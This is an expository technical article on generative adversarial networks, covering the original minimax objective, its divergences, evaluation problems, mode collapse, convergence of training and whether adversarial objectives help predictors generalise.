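# Generative adversarial networks as a training objective: from density estimation to predictive generalisation

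## What is the adversarial objective, and what was it built to estimate?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, such as images. The discriminator receives both real data and the generator's output, and estimates the probability that each item is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, and the generator to produce data that the discriminator rates as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method as a way to learn the distribution behind a collection of images.

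Researchers later attached discriminators to predictors as well. A predictor is a network judged by its generalisation, meaning its performance on data outside the training set. Examples include classifiers that identify the object in a photograph, segmenters that label every pixel, weather forecasters and language models. The unseen data may come from the same distribution as the training set or from a shifted one, such as night photographs when all the labelled ones show daylight. A generator can produce convincing pictures without any network getting better at identifying what is in them, so the step from generation to prediction needs separate evidence. The 2014 paper suggested this step but gave no evidence for it.

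### Density estimation and its cost

The original task was density estimation, which means using a finite set of examples to build a model density $p_{model}(x)$ that resembles the unknown probability density $p_{data}(x)$ the examples were drawn from. In one dimension this can be as easy as fitting a bell curve to people's heights. But an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and nearly every setting of those pixels looks like static. A good model has to put most of its probability on the small fraction of settings that look like digits.

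The usual criterion is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters $\theta$ that give the training examples the highest joint probability:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_{model}(x^{(i)};\theta)$$

With unlimited data, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, the average of $\log(p_{data}/p_{model})$ over real data. The divergence is zero when the two densities agree and becomes very large when the model assigns almost no density to something that occurs in the data.

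A probability density has to integrate to one over all possible inputs, so raising it on the training images means lowering it elsewhere, and the training procedure has to compute by how much. For a flexible deep network, this can require an integral over every possible image, which is intractable.

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) groups the ways around this obstacle by their drawbacks. Some models split the density into a product of one-dimensional pieces, with each pixel or sound sample conditional on the ones before it. Their likelihood is exact, but they generate slowly, one element at a time. WaveNet, a speech model from DeepMind, needed two minutes of computation for one second of audio. Other models pass simple noise through an invertible function, so the noise must have as many dimensions as the data. Variational methods maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, and if the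 bound is loose, the model can learn the wrong distribution even with infinite data. Deep Boltzmann machines, an important model family before 2014, rely on Markov chains, which reach a sample through many small random changes. The chains can converge very slowly, and there is no clear test for whether they have converged.

Goodfellow and his co-authors did away with an explicit formula for the density. Their generator $G$ takes a noise vector $z$ from a simple distribution and outputs $x = G(z)$ in a single pass. This defines the distribution $p_g$ of the outputs only implicitly, so we can sample from it but can't evaluate its density at a point. $G$ has to be differentiable, so that small changes in its parameters make small, computable changes in its output, but there are few other restrictions. The discriminator compares $p_g$ with $p_{data}$ using only samples from each.

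### The game and the algorithm

The discriminator $D$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that its input came from the data. The two networks play a minimax game over one value function, which $D$ maximises and $G$ minimises:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x)\big)\big]$$

The left-hand expectation is high when $D$ gives real items a probability near 1, and the right-hand one is high when $D$ gives generated items a probability near 0. Only the right-hand one depends on $G$. For the discriminator, the objective is the ordinary two-class classification loss with its sign reversed. Its training is unusual only in that the generated items keep changing as $G$ is trained.

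Training $D$ to completion before every change to $G$ would cost too much, and on a finite dataset $D$ would overfit. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated instead:

1. Draw a small batch of noise vectors and run them through $G$; draw an equal batch of real examples.
2. Move the parameters of $D$ one small step in the direction that raises the batch average of $\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(G(z)))$.
3. Repeat these two steps $k$ times. The authors used $k = 1$, the cheapest choice.
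4. Draw a fresh batch of noise and move the parameters of $G$ one small step in the direction that lowers the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$.
5. Go back to the start.

In the generator's step, the original adversarial signal is a gradient that runs back through the discriminator into the generated image, and from there into the generator's parameters. For each pixel, it gives the change that would make $D$ rate the image as more likely real. The generator receives only this gradient and never a real example. "Generative Adversarial Nets" suggests that this may give a statistical advantage, because the method cannot copy pieces of the training images directly into the generator's parameters.

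The same route works only when the output is continuous, which is a serious restriction for text. The gradient indicates small changes to the output, and a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. In the NIPS reviews of *Generative Adversarial Nets*, one referee suggested training the method to write sentences. The authors replied that this would need an extension to discrete variables, which they left to future work.

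### What an optimal discriminator reveals

Suppose $G$ stays fixed and $D$ may be any function at all. Writing the value as an integral over $x$ gives

$$V = \int p_{data}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))\,dx$$

and because $D$ can take a different value at every $x$, each point is a separate problem. The expression $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ has slope $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. Hence

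$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Dividing $D^*$ by $1 - D^*$ gives the density ratio $p_{data}(x)/p_g(x)$, which is how much more probable $x$ is under the data than under the generator. A classifier trained only on samples labelled "real" or "generated" can therefore estimate this ratio, even though nobody can write down either density. In his tutorial, Goodfellow treats this use of supervised learning as the approximation that distinguishes GANs from other models, which rely on bounds or Markov chains. It also means that GANs can fail in the same ways as supervised learning, by overfitting or underfitting.

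Putting $D^*$ back into the value function shows what the generator minimises when its opponent is perfect. Let $m = (p_{data} + p_g)/2$ be the even mixture of the two distributions. Then $D^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{data}/m$ and $1 - D^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_g/m$. Each expectation contributes a $-\log 2$ and a KL divergence to the mixture:

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + KL(p_{data}\,\|\,m) + KL(p_g\,\|\,m) = -\log 4 + 2\,JSD(p_{data}\,\|\,p_g)$$

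JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of those two KL terms. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. So the lowest value the generator can reach is $-\log 4$, about $-1.386$, and it does so only by reproducing the data distribution exactly. $D^*$ is then one half everywhere.

For example, the data might produce outcome A with probability 0.8 and outcome B with probability 0.2, while the generator produces each with probability 0.5.

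| | Data | Generator | Optimal $D$ | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.615 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.286 | 0.4 |

The mixture is (0.65, 0.35). The KL divergence to it is about 0.054 nats (units of natural logarithm) from the data and about 0.047 from the generator, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.051. The value of the game is $-1.386 + 2 \times 0.051 \approx -1.285$, a little above the minimum. In the generator's step, an A contributes $\log(1 - 0.615) \approx -0.956$ to the loss and a B contributes $\log(1 - 0.286) \approx -0.336$. The loss is lower for A, so the step correctly moves probability towards A. If the discriminator then stayed frozen, the generator would minimise its loss by always producing A, overshooting 0.8. Goodfellow and his co-authors warned that $G$ can collapse onto too few outputs in this way if it trains for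 too long without updates to $D$.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" also proves that the procedure converges, but the proof updates the distribution $p_g$ directly and lets $D$ reach its optimum at every step. Real training updates network parameters, and the problem is then no longer convex, as the proof needs it to be. Goodfellow et al. acknowledged this limitation. One referee wrote that the result "says nothing about realistic situations", and their reply to NIPS defended it as a check that the criterion is sensible, comparable to a consistency proof for any other estimator.

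Even in the ideal case, the choice of divergence matters when the model cannot match the data. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of several. Minimising the KL divergence spread the Gaussian over all the data and a good deal of empty space, while minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence placed it on just one cluster. For some time many people, including Goodfellow, thought this difference explained why GAN images look sharp. Goodfellow had dropped the explanation by 2016, because GANs that minimise the KL divergence also produced sharp images and covered few clusters.

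### The loss that people use in practice

In practice, the minimax game gives the generator a weak signal early in training, when it has the most to learn. Early samples are so poor that $D$ rejects them with near certainty, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is then almost flat as a function of the discriminator's raw score $a$. If $D = \sigma(a)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function that maps $a$ to a value between 0 and 1, the slope of $\log(1 - \sigma(a))$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$. A sample with $D = 0.01$ therefore gives the generator a signal of size 0.01.

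Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. The slope of this non-saturating loss, $-\log\sigma(a)$, is $-(1 - D)$, which has magnitude 0.99 at $D = 0.01$. Both losses push the score in the same direction and have the same fixed point, but the non-saturating loss pushes hardest when $D$ is near 0 and the original when $D$ is near 1.

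With this change, the two networks no longer share one value function, and the derivation above no longer describes the generator's steps. Goodfellow called the motivation heuristic, the idea being that each player should have a strong gradient when it is losing. He saw no need to weaken the discriminator to keep the contest even. The density ratio is right only when $D$ is optimal, so he preferred to fix a vanishing gradient with a better loss.

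### The evidence of 2014

A GAN provides no density to evaluate, so "Generative Adversarial Nets" scores the model indirectly. The paper places a small Gaussian on each generated sample, averages the Gaussians to form a density (a Parzen window estimate), and computes the log-likelihood of held-out test images under that density. It chooses the width of the Gaussians using separate validation data. The scores below are in nats, and higher is better.

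| Model | MNIST | Toronto Face Database |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| Adversarial nets | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

The GAN had the highest estimated log-likelihood on digits, 225 against 214 for the next-best model. On faces it came second, 2057 against 2110, a gap smaller than the combined standard error. Goodfellow et al. wrote that this measure has "somewhat high variance and does not perform well in high dimensional spaces", and used it because they knew of nothing better. They claimed only that their sample images were competitive with those from the better models of the day.

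The caveat was too mild. Theis and colleagues scored real MNIST training images by the same method, as if a model had produced them, and got 243. A trivial model that drew at random from 10,000 k-means cluster centres scored 313, although its true log-likelihood is minus infinity. A measure that ranks cluster centres above real digits can't show that a model scoring 225 is better than one scoring 214, so the 2014 numbers are only of historical interest. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that annealed importance sampling, which estimates the likelihood through a series of intermediate distributions, is about two orders of magnitude more accurate.

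Theis and his co-authors also made an argument about prediction. It involves a mixture that draws from a good joint model of images and labels, $p$, one time in a hundred, and otherwise from a model that produces noise, $q$. The mixture's samples are noise 99% of the time, yet its log-likelihood is lower than that of $p$ by at most $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats. This is a small drop, since models of even small colour images can differ by thousands of nats. A real photograph is vastly more probable under $p$ than under $q$, so when the mixture is used to label one, Bayes' rule gives nearly all the weight to $p$, and the mixture classifies about as well as $p$ alone. A model can therefore classify well without producing good samples. Good samples also don't guarantee a good model, since a lookup table of training images yields perfect samples but fits new images badly. A generative model therefore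 has to be evaluated on the task that people want it for.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" nonetheless lists prediction among its possible extensions. It suggests that features from the discriminator, or from an extra network that infers $z$ from $x$, could help classifiers when labelled data are scarce (semi-supervised learning), but it reports no experiment on this. A referee wrote that, even with exact maximum likelihood, it was "not clear at all" that generative models would become very useful for labelling images. In their reply in the NIPS file, Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that such models could be useful there, and said that speech recognition, machine translation and speech synthesis were more likely to benefit.

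### An earlier contest, over internal features

Two decades earlier, Schmidhuber (1992) had already trained networks against each other in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*. An encoder turns each input into a code made up of a few numbers, $y_1, \dots, y_n$. For each $y_i$, an opposing network predicts its value from the other numbers and is trained to reduce its squared error, while the encoder is trained to make these predictions fail. If the encoder succeeds completely, no part of the code carries information about any other part, and the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of the numbers in its code.

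Schmidhuber hoped this would improve prediction. Independent features should speed up supervised learning, and superfluous units would become inactive, keeping the code as simple as the data allow, with "a potential for better generalization capabilities". His experiments on toy problems showed that the principle could work, but he did not use them to test for these benefits.

Researchers disagree about how closely predictability minimisation (PM) resembles a GAN. One of the 2014 referees asked whether the new method should be called "inverse PM", since a GAN turns independent numbers into data, the reverse of what PM does. In the published paper, Goodfellow and colleagues listed three differences: PM is only a regulariser added to another task; its networks compete over a single number, whereas a GAN's generator outputs a whole image; and it minimises an objective, whereas a GAN is trained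 through a minimax game. Schmidhuber rejected the third difference in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019).

The 1992 text supports Schmidhuber on that point. It describes some versions with several weighted terms, but in the one he preferred and used in all his reported experiments, the encoder maximises the same function that its opponents minimise, and it has no other task. This also weakens the claim about regularisers. The two designs do differ in what their networks exchange, and this is the difference that matters for image generation. For predictors, one later line of work is closer to the older design than to GANs, because the older design's adversary acts on features inside a network.

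### Two meanings of "adversarial"

"Adversarial" has a second meaning in machine learning. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that a classifier labels correctly until a change too small to see makes it choose another label. "Adversarial training" often means training on such inputs. Goodfellow and Bengio (2017) define it that way in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, and say its purposes are robustness to attack and lower error on clean test data.

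The latter purpose causes confusion because it is also a form of generalisation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reduced a network's test error on MNIST by training it on perturbed digits. Their method searches for the worst small change to a given input and trains the network to keep its answer despite that change. Unlike a GAN, it has no discriminator and does not compare distributions. A GAN sets up a contest between two networks. In ACM's *Adversarial Machine Learning with Ian Goodfellow*, Goodfellow said the designer creates this contest for its side effect, and he contrasted it with real conflicts such as the one between spammers and spam filters.

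Adversarial examples suggest a possible problem for GAN training. If tiny changes to an input can make a classifier confident of a class without any visible trace of that class, a generator might likewise raise the discriminator's score without making its samples more realistic. The 2014 paper mentions this as a reason why GAN training could be inefficient. The same problem could affect any predictor that learns from a discriminator.

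### Where a discriminator can act on a predictor

In most of the later work the predictor keeps its ordinary loss, such as the error on labelled examples, and the designer adds an adversarial term with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{task} + \lambda L_{adv}$$

The effect of the adversarial term depends on what the discriminator is given. When it is given real and generated inputs, as in the original GAN, the predictor benefits indirectly. It either reuses layers that the discriminator learned while separating real images from generated ones, or trains on extra examples from the generator.

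The adversarial objective can also be applied to internal features, as it was in predictability minimisation. For example, a discriminator can take a hidden layer of the predictor as input and predict which of two datasets an image came from, such as labelled day photographs or unlabelled night ones. Training uses the discriminator's gradient to change the layer until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the datasets, in the hope that a classifier built on that layer will work on both.

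When the adversarial objective is applied to outputs, the predictor acts as the generator, and the discriminator compares its predictions with true answers. This suits tasks with many acceptable answers. For example, a network that minimises squared error on the next frame of a video has to average over the possible futures, which produces a blurred frame. A discriminator can reject that frame because real frames are sharp.

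Finally, the discriminator's score can act as a reward. Goodfellow described even the ordinary generator as learning by "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", because its training doesn't specify which image each noise vector should produce, only how well each output scored. Unlike in usual reinforcement learning, the generator has access to the gradient of the reward, and the reward function changes as the discriminator trains. A language model that samples discrete words doesn't have this gradient, and its reward function still changes. It can still learn from the score alone, by raising the probability of sentences that scored highly.

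## What does a discriminator measure when data and networks are finite?

The ideal theory assumes that the discriminator can be any function, reaches its optimum, and has unlimited data. A real discriminator is a network of fixed size that takes a few training steps at a time on a finite set of images. It therefore no longer measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and training can appear to have converged while the generator's distribution is still far from the data. A predictor trained with an adversarial term receives the same imperfect signal.

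### When the two distributions barely overlap

Suppose the data always equal 0 and the generator always outputs the number $\theta$. Unless $\theta$ is exactly 0, a perfect discriminator separates the two without error, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The divergence is therefore the same at $\theta = 5$ and $\theta = 0.001$, although 0.001 is much closer to the data. Its gradient is zero at both points, so the generator can't use it to move $\theta$ towards 0.

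Images are close to this case. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into several thousand pixels can only produce images on a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Natural photographs may well occupy a thin region too, and two such surfaces hardly ever coincide.

The non-saturating loss solves only part of this problem. It stays sensitive to the discriminator's score, but the score must also change with the image. If the discriminator gives the same low score to every image near the generator's output, the gradient is still zero.

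In practice the discriminator stops short of its optimum, and the generator usually still gets some gradient from it. Barnett (2018) concludes in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* that one should avoid over-training the discriminator, which is the opposite of Goodfellow's advice. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Flow Models* that their method does not solve this difficulty, and they go back to an older copy of the discriminator when training stalls.

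### Changing the divergence

One response was to change what the discriminator estimates. In 2016 Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka generalised the game with f-GAN, which can target any f-divergence. An f-divergence averages a convex function $f$ of the density ratio, with $f(1) = 0$:

$$I_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_g(x)}\right)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f^*(h(x))]$$

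Here $h$ is the discriminator's output and $f^*(t) = \sup_u (ut - f(u))$. The right-hand side can be estimated from samples alone, and the optimal $h$ makes the two sides equal. Choosing $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the KL divergence from data to model, and another choice gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence up to a factor of two. But every f-divergence depends only on the density ratio. Where the distributions do not overlap, this ratio is zero or infinite however far apart they are, so changing $f$ does not restore the missing gradient.

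Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou took distance into account in 2017 with the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN). Its discriminator, which they called a critic, outputs any real number instead of a probability. The only restriction is that its score may not change faster than the input does (a 1-Lipschitz function). The largest difference in average score that such a critic can achieve is the Wasserstein distance:

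$$W = \sup_{D\ \text{1-Lipschitz}} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[D(x)]$$

For the two points above, $W = |\theta|$, which has a slope of size 1 everywhere except at the solution. Designers enforce the restriction approximately, by clipping the critic's weights or by penalising gradients whose size differs from 1 (WGAN-GP).

The Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a finite set of samples from it can also be large. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) considered a Gaussian in many dimensions, scaled so that a typical sample has length about 1. They proved that its Wasserstein distance from a set of its own samples is at least 1.1, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for any finite set. So if a perfect critic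 compared generated samples with the training set, even a perfect generator would seem to fail, and one that had memorised the training set would seem to succeed. WGANs avoid this result because their critics are ordinary networks, too limited to compute the true Wasserstein distance.

### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

Arora and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that a GAN does estimate. The neural net distance between two distributions is the largest difference that any discriminator with $p$ parameters can find between them. They said that a distance generalises if its value on finite samples is within $\epsilon$ of its value on the full distributions. They proved that the neural net distance generalises once the number of samples $m$ is large enough, which, leaving out factors that depend on the loss and the smoothness of the network, means

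$$m \gtrsim \frac{p \log(p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The proof works because a network with $p$ parameters can represent only a limited number of noticeably different discriminators, so with enough samples the average score is accurate for all of them at once.

The same theorem implies that if no discriminator of that size can distinguish $m$ samples from the whole distribution, none can detect a generator that produces only those $m$ images. The images need not come from the training set, since any $m$ draws from the data distribution would do. Giving the discriminator more real images does not help, because the limit is its size. A discriminator output that stays at one half therefore does not prove that the generator has learned the distribution.

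Meitz (2021), in *Statistical inference for generative adversarial networks*, proved a more reassuring result, but it does not remove this problem. As the sample grows, the set of solutions to the training problem approaches that for the full population. The proof assumes that some algorithm finds the solutions. It also keeps the discriminator's size fixed, so a population solution may itself lack variety.

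For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the ratio $p/\epsilon^2$ is already 100 million images, far more than most training sets contain. The theorem proves that a generator with limited variety can win, but an experiment was needed to test whether ordinary training produces one and how severe the shortage would be.

### Estimating variety from duplicates

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to test for mode collapse, the failure in which a generator covers only part of the variety in the data. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a generator chooses evenly among $N$ images, a batch of $M$ contains a duplicate with probability of about $1 - e^{-M^2/2N}$. Arora and Zhang drew a batch of generated images, had a program pick out the 20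 most similar pairs, and looked through those pairs for near-duplicates. If batches of 400 contain a duplicate half of the time, the formula gives an $N$ of roughly 115,000. Arora and Zhang used the simpler and looser estimate $M^2$, which gives 160,000.

That result came from DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The generator had less variety than its training set, and far less than human faces have. The closest training photographs did not match the duplicates, so the network had not simply memorised its data. ALI, a GAN that also learns to infer the noise vector from an image, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates, which suggests it can generate about a million distinct faces.

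One test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, used a Stacked GAN, the best model for that dataset at the time. A batch of 50 was enough for cars and frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed 500. A single figure for the whole dataset would not have shown these differences between classes, which matter when training a classifier on generated images.

The test relies on people to decide what counts as a duplicate. A generator that produces one image far too often will also fail it, even if the rest of its output is varied, though Arora and Zhang argued that such an imbalance would be a fault in itself. The test also needs sharp images, so Arora and Zhang could not apply it to variational autoencoders, which generated faces too blurred to compare. Their results on bedroom photographs were inconclusive.

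In a further experiment, they enlarged DCGAN's discriminator and kept the other settings fixed. The variety of generated samples rose almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. This agrees with the theory, though they called the experiment a crude first test.

A mixture of generators did not solve the problem. Arora and colleagues had proved that a large enough mixture of sufficiently flexible generators can reach an approximate equilibrium with any discriminator of limited size. A mixture also improved the Inception Score, which is high when a pretrained classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five DCGANs scored 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single DCGAN and 7.34 for one of about the same total size as the mixture. But in the birthday test, a mixture of three produced duplicate faces at the same batch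 size as a single DCGAN.

### Why training can circle the solution

So far the question has been which generators could win. Training may also fail to settle on any of them, even when the networks are as simple as possible. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed this with the Dirac-GAN, which has one parameter on each side. The data are always 0, the generator always outputs $\theta$, and the discriminator's score for an input $x$ is $\psi x$. In their convention a high score means "generated". Up to a constant, the objective is $f(\psi\theta)$ with $f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$. The generator lowers it and the discriminator raises it. With very small steps, the parameters move at the rates

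$$\dot\theta = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \dot\psi = \theta f'(\psi\theta)$$

The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$. If we multiply the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $\psi$, and add the results, the right-hand sides cancel. So $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ is constant, and the pair $(\theta, \psi)$ moves around the equilibrium on a circle.

Training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$. The discriminator increases $\psi$, which pushes $\theta$ down towards 0. The generator is perfect at $\theta = 0$, but $\psi$ is then at its largest and pushes $\theta$ on to negative values. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and $\theta$ overshoots 0 again in the other direction.

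Finite steps do not help. If both networks update simultaneously with step size $h$, each update multiplies $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ by $1 + h^2 f'(\psi\theta)^2$, so the pair spirals outwards. With $h = 1$, the first two updates increase this sum from 1 to 1.25 and then to about 1.43. Alternating updates, which GANs normally use, produced stable cycles in experiments by Mescheder and colleagues.

WGAN does not converge here either if the critic takes a fixed number of steps per generator step, because the best critic jumps from one extreme slope to the other as $\theta$ crosses zero. The non-saturating loss converges in the limit of small steps, but extremely slowly.

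A gradient penalty adds friction. Subtracting $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ from the discriminator's objective changes its equation to $\dot\psi = \theta f'(\psi\theta) - \gamma\psi$. The same calculation now gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{\theta^2 + \psi^2}{2} = -\gamma\psi^2$$

and the circle becomes an inward spiral. Near the solution, any $\gamma$ below 1 leaves some rotation, and at $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears. For full networks, the corresponding term is

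$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}\!\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right]$$

which penalises any slope of the discriminator at real images. A second version, $R_2$, does the same at generated images. Unlike the penalty in WGAN-GP, both push the slope towards 0 instead of 1. They matter when images lie on a thin surface, since otherwise nothing makes the discriminator flatten its slope in directions that lead off the surface, even when the generator is already perfect.

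Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with either penalty converges for general networks, but only if it starts close enough to a solution and takes small enough steps. The proof does not cover training from a random start, and it requires that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from the data. In their image experiments, training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse, while $R_1$ gave stable training on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on faces at a resolution of 1024 × 1024. They acknowledged that WGAN-GP had worked well in practice even though it fails on the Dirac-GAN, a toy problem.

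Circling gives a second explanation for mode collapse. Goodfellow and his co-authors warned that a generator can collapse onto too few outputs while the discriminator is frozen, and Barnett proved that collapsing is the generator's best response to any continuous discriminator with bounded inputs. Once the discriminator updates, it learns to reject the favoured output, and the generator moves to another. Barnett illustrates this with an earlier experiment by Metz and colleagues on a ring of Gaussian clusters, where the generator produced one cluster at a time and kept switching clusters.

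These penalties are now a standard part of GAN design. R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues published around the start of 2025, combines $R_1$ and $R_2$ with a relativistic loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores of paired real and generated images. According to Lin and colleagues, R3GAN reached the best results on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels with a simpler recipe than earlier GANs and revived interest in adversarial training.

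### Small datasets and discriminators that memorise

A larger discriminator can detect more missing variety, but it needs more data. The generalisation guarantee of Arora and colleagues no longer applies to a discriminator with a million parameters trained on a few thousand photographs. Such a discriminator can learn to recognise individual training images and classify everything else as generated. If the scores of held-out real images drop towards those of generated images while the training images keep scoring high, the discriminator has overfitted. Its gradient then no longer guides the generator towards what real images have in common. With unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, the generator could minimise its loss only by reproducing the training set.

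A common remedy is discriminator augmentation, which Karras and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training with limited data. It randomly shifts, rotates or otherwise changes both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them, which makes memorising harder. Lin and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large dataset, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images in the features of a pretrained classifier, and lower is better. Augmentation improved FID from 3.98 to 3.86 in one setting and from 2.54 to 2.38 in another. Lin and colleagues suspect that it also builds in assumptions about images, because the discriminator learns to tolerate the changes the designer chose.

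Husain, De Bortoli and Nock (2026), in *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, express this trade-off in a single bound. They take any trained generative model $\mu$, train a discriminator to separate its samples from real data, and multiply the model's density by the density ratio that the discriminator estimates. In the earlier two-outcome example, this changes the generator's probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, which match the data exactly.

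A discriminator from a limited set $\mathcal{H}$ gives only a partial correction, $\mu^{\mathcal{H}}$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its distance from the true distribution $P$ satisfies

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(P,\mu^{\mathcal{H}}) \le D_{f,\mathcal{H}}(\hat P,\mu) - I_f(\mu^{\mathcal{H}}:\mu) + \mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) + 2\|\mathcal{H}\|\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term on the right is the gap between the original model and the $n$ training examples $\hat P$. The second is the gain from refinement, which grows as $\mathcal{H}$ becomes richer. The third, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the discriminators in $\mathcal{H}$ can fit random labels, and it also grows with $\mathcal{H}$. The last term is sampling error, where $\|\mathcal{H}\|$ is the largest output a discriminator in $\mathcal{H}$ can give. Husain and colleagues therefore recommend discriminators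 that are expressive but well regularised.

The bound is proved but not tested in experiments, and it assumes that training finds the best discriminator in $\mathcal{H}$. The underlying identity also requires $\mathcal{H}$ to be convex, meaning that the average of any two discriminators in $\mathcal{H}$ is also in $\mathcal{H}$. Sets of networks of a fixed size are generally not convex. The distance on the left side of the bound includes only differences that $\mathcal{H}$ can detect, so a refined model could satisfy the bound and still lack variety.

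### Are GANs good density estimators?

To get an exact density from a GAN, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, used an invertible network as the generator. Each image then corresponds to exactly one noise vector, and the change-of-variables formula gives its exact log-likelihood:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_z(G^{-1}(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial G^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

For each dataset they trained one architecture in three ways: by maximum likelihood, against a WGAN-GP critic, and with a weighted sum of both objectives. The likelihoods below are for held-out test images. The MODE score is a variant of the Inception Score that also compares the proportions of generated digits with the true proportions.

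| Training | MNIST log-likelihood (nats, higher is better) | MNIST MODE score | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3334.56 | 7.42 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | 1604.09 | 9.24 | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both | 3342.95 | 9.37 | 4.21 | 3.90 |

Adversarial training produced better-looking samples and much worse densities. On real photographs, the adversarial model scored 8.53, worse than the 8 that a model would score by giving all 256 brightness levels of every pixel the same probability. Its likelihood kept falling as its samples improved, and it fell equally on training and validation images, so memorisation was not the cause. Combining the objectives gave the best result in both MNIST columns, but only a compromise on CIFAR-10.

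The experiment also confirms how poor the Parzen estimates of 2014 were. For the MNIST model trained by maximum likelihood, Parzen estimation gave about 160 nats, while the exact value was 3,335.

A typical GAN generator is not invertible and has fewer noise dimensions than pixels. It therefore puts all its probability on a thin surface, so almost any new image has a density of zero. Grover and colleagues also found that a simple mixture of Gaussians beat their adversarially trained models on both likelihood and sample scores. GANs are therefore poor density estimators by the usual criterion, held-out likelihood, but their features or samples may still help a predictor.

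### Does the adversarial objective generalise differently?

Lin and colleagues suggest why an adversarial objective might still be useful. They compare it with flow matching, a leading method that turns noise into images in many small steps and learns each step by minimising squared error. With unlimited capacity, both methods would only reproduce the training images. A finite network has to fill the gaps between those images, and they suggest that the two objectives lead it to do so differently. Squared error penalises all pixel changes of the same size equally, including those that make an image unrealistic. A discriminator learns which changes make an image unrealistic, so it may keep the generator closer to realistic images.

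Many different mappings from noise to images produce the same distribution, and the usual GAN objective does not favour any of them, so the generator can drift from one to another during training. In their own model, Lin and colleagues added a penalty on the squared distance between each noise vector and its output, which favours a single mapping, and reduced the penalty's weight as training went on. Without the penalty, a standard transformer diverged, with an FID above 170 after 20 epochs. With the best settings, the FID was about 54 at the same point.

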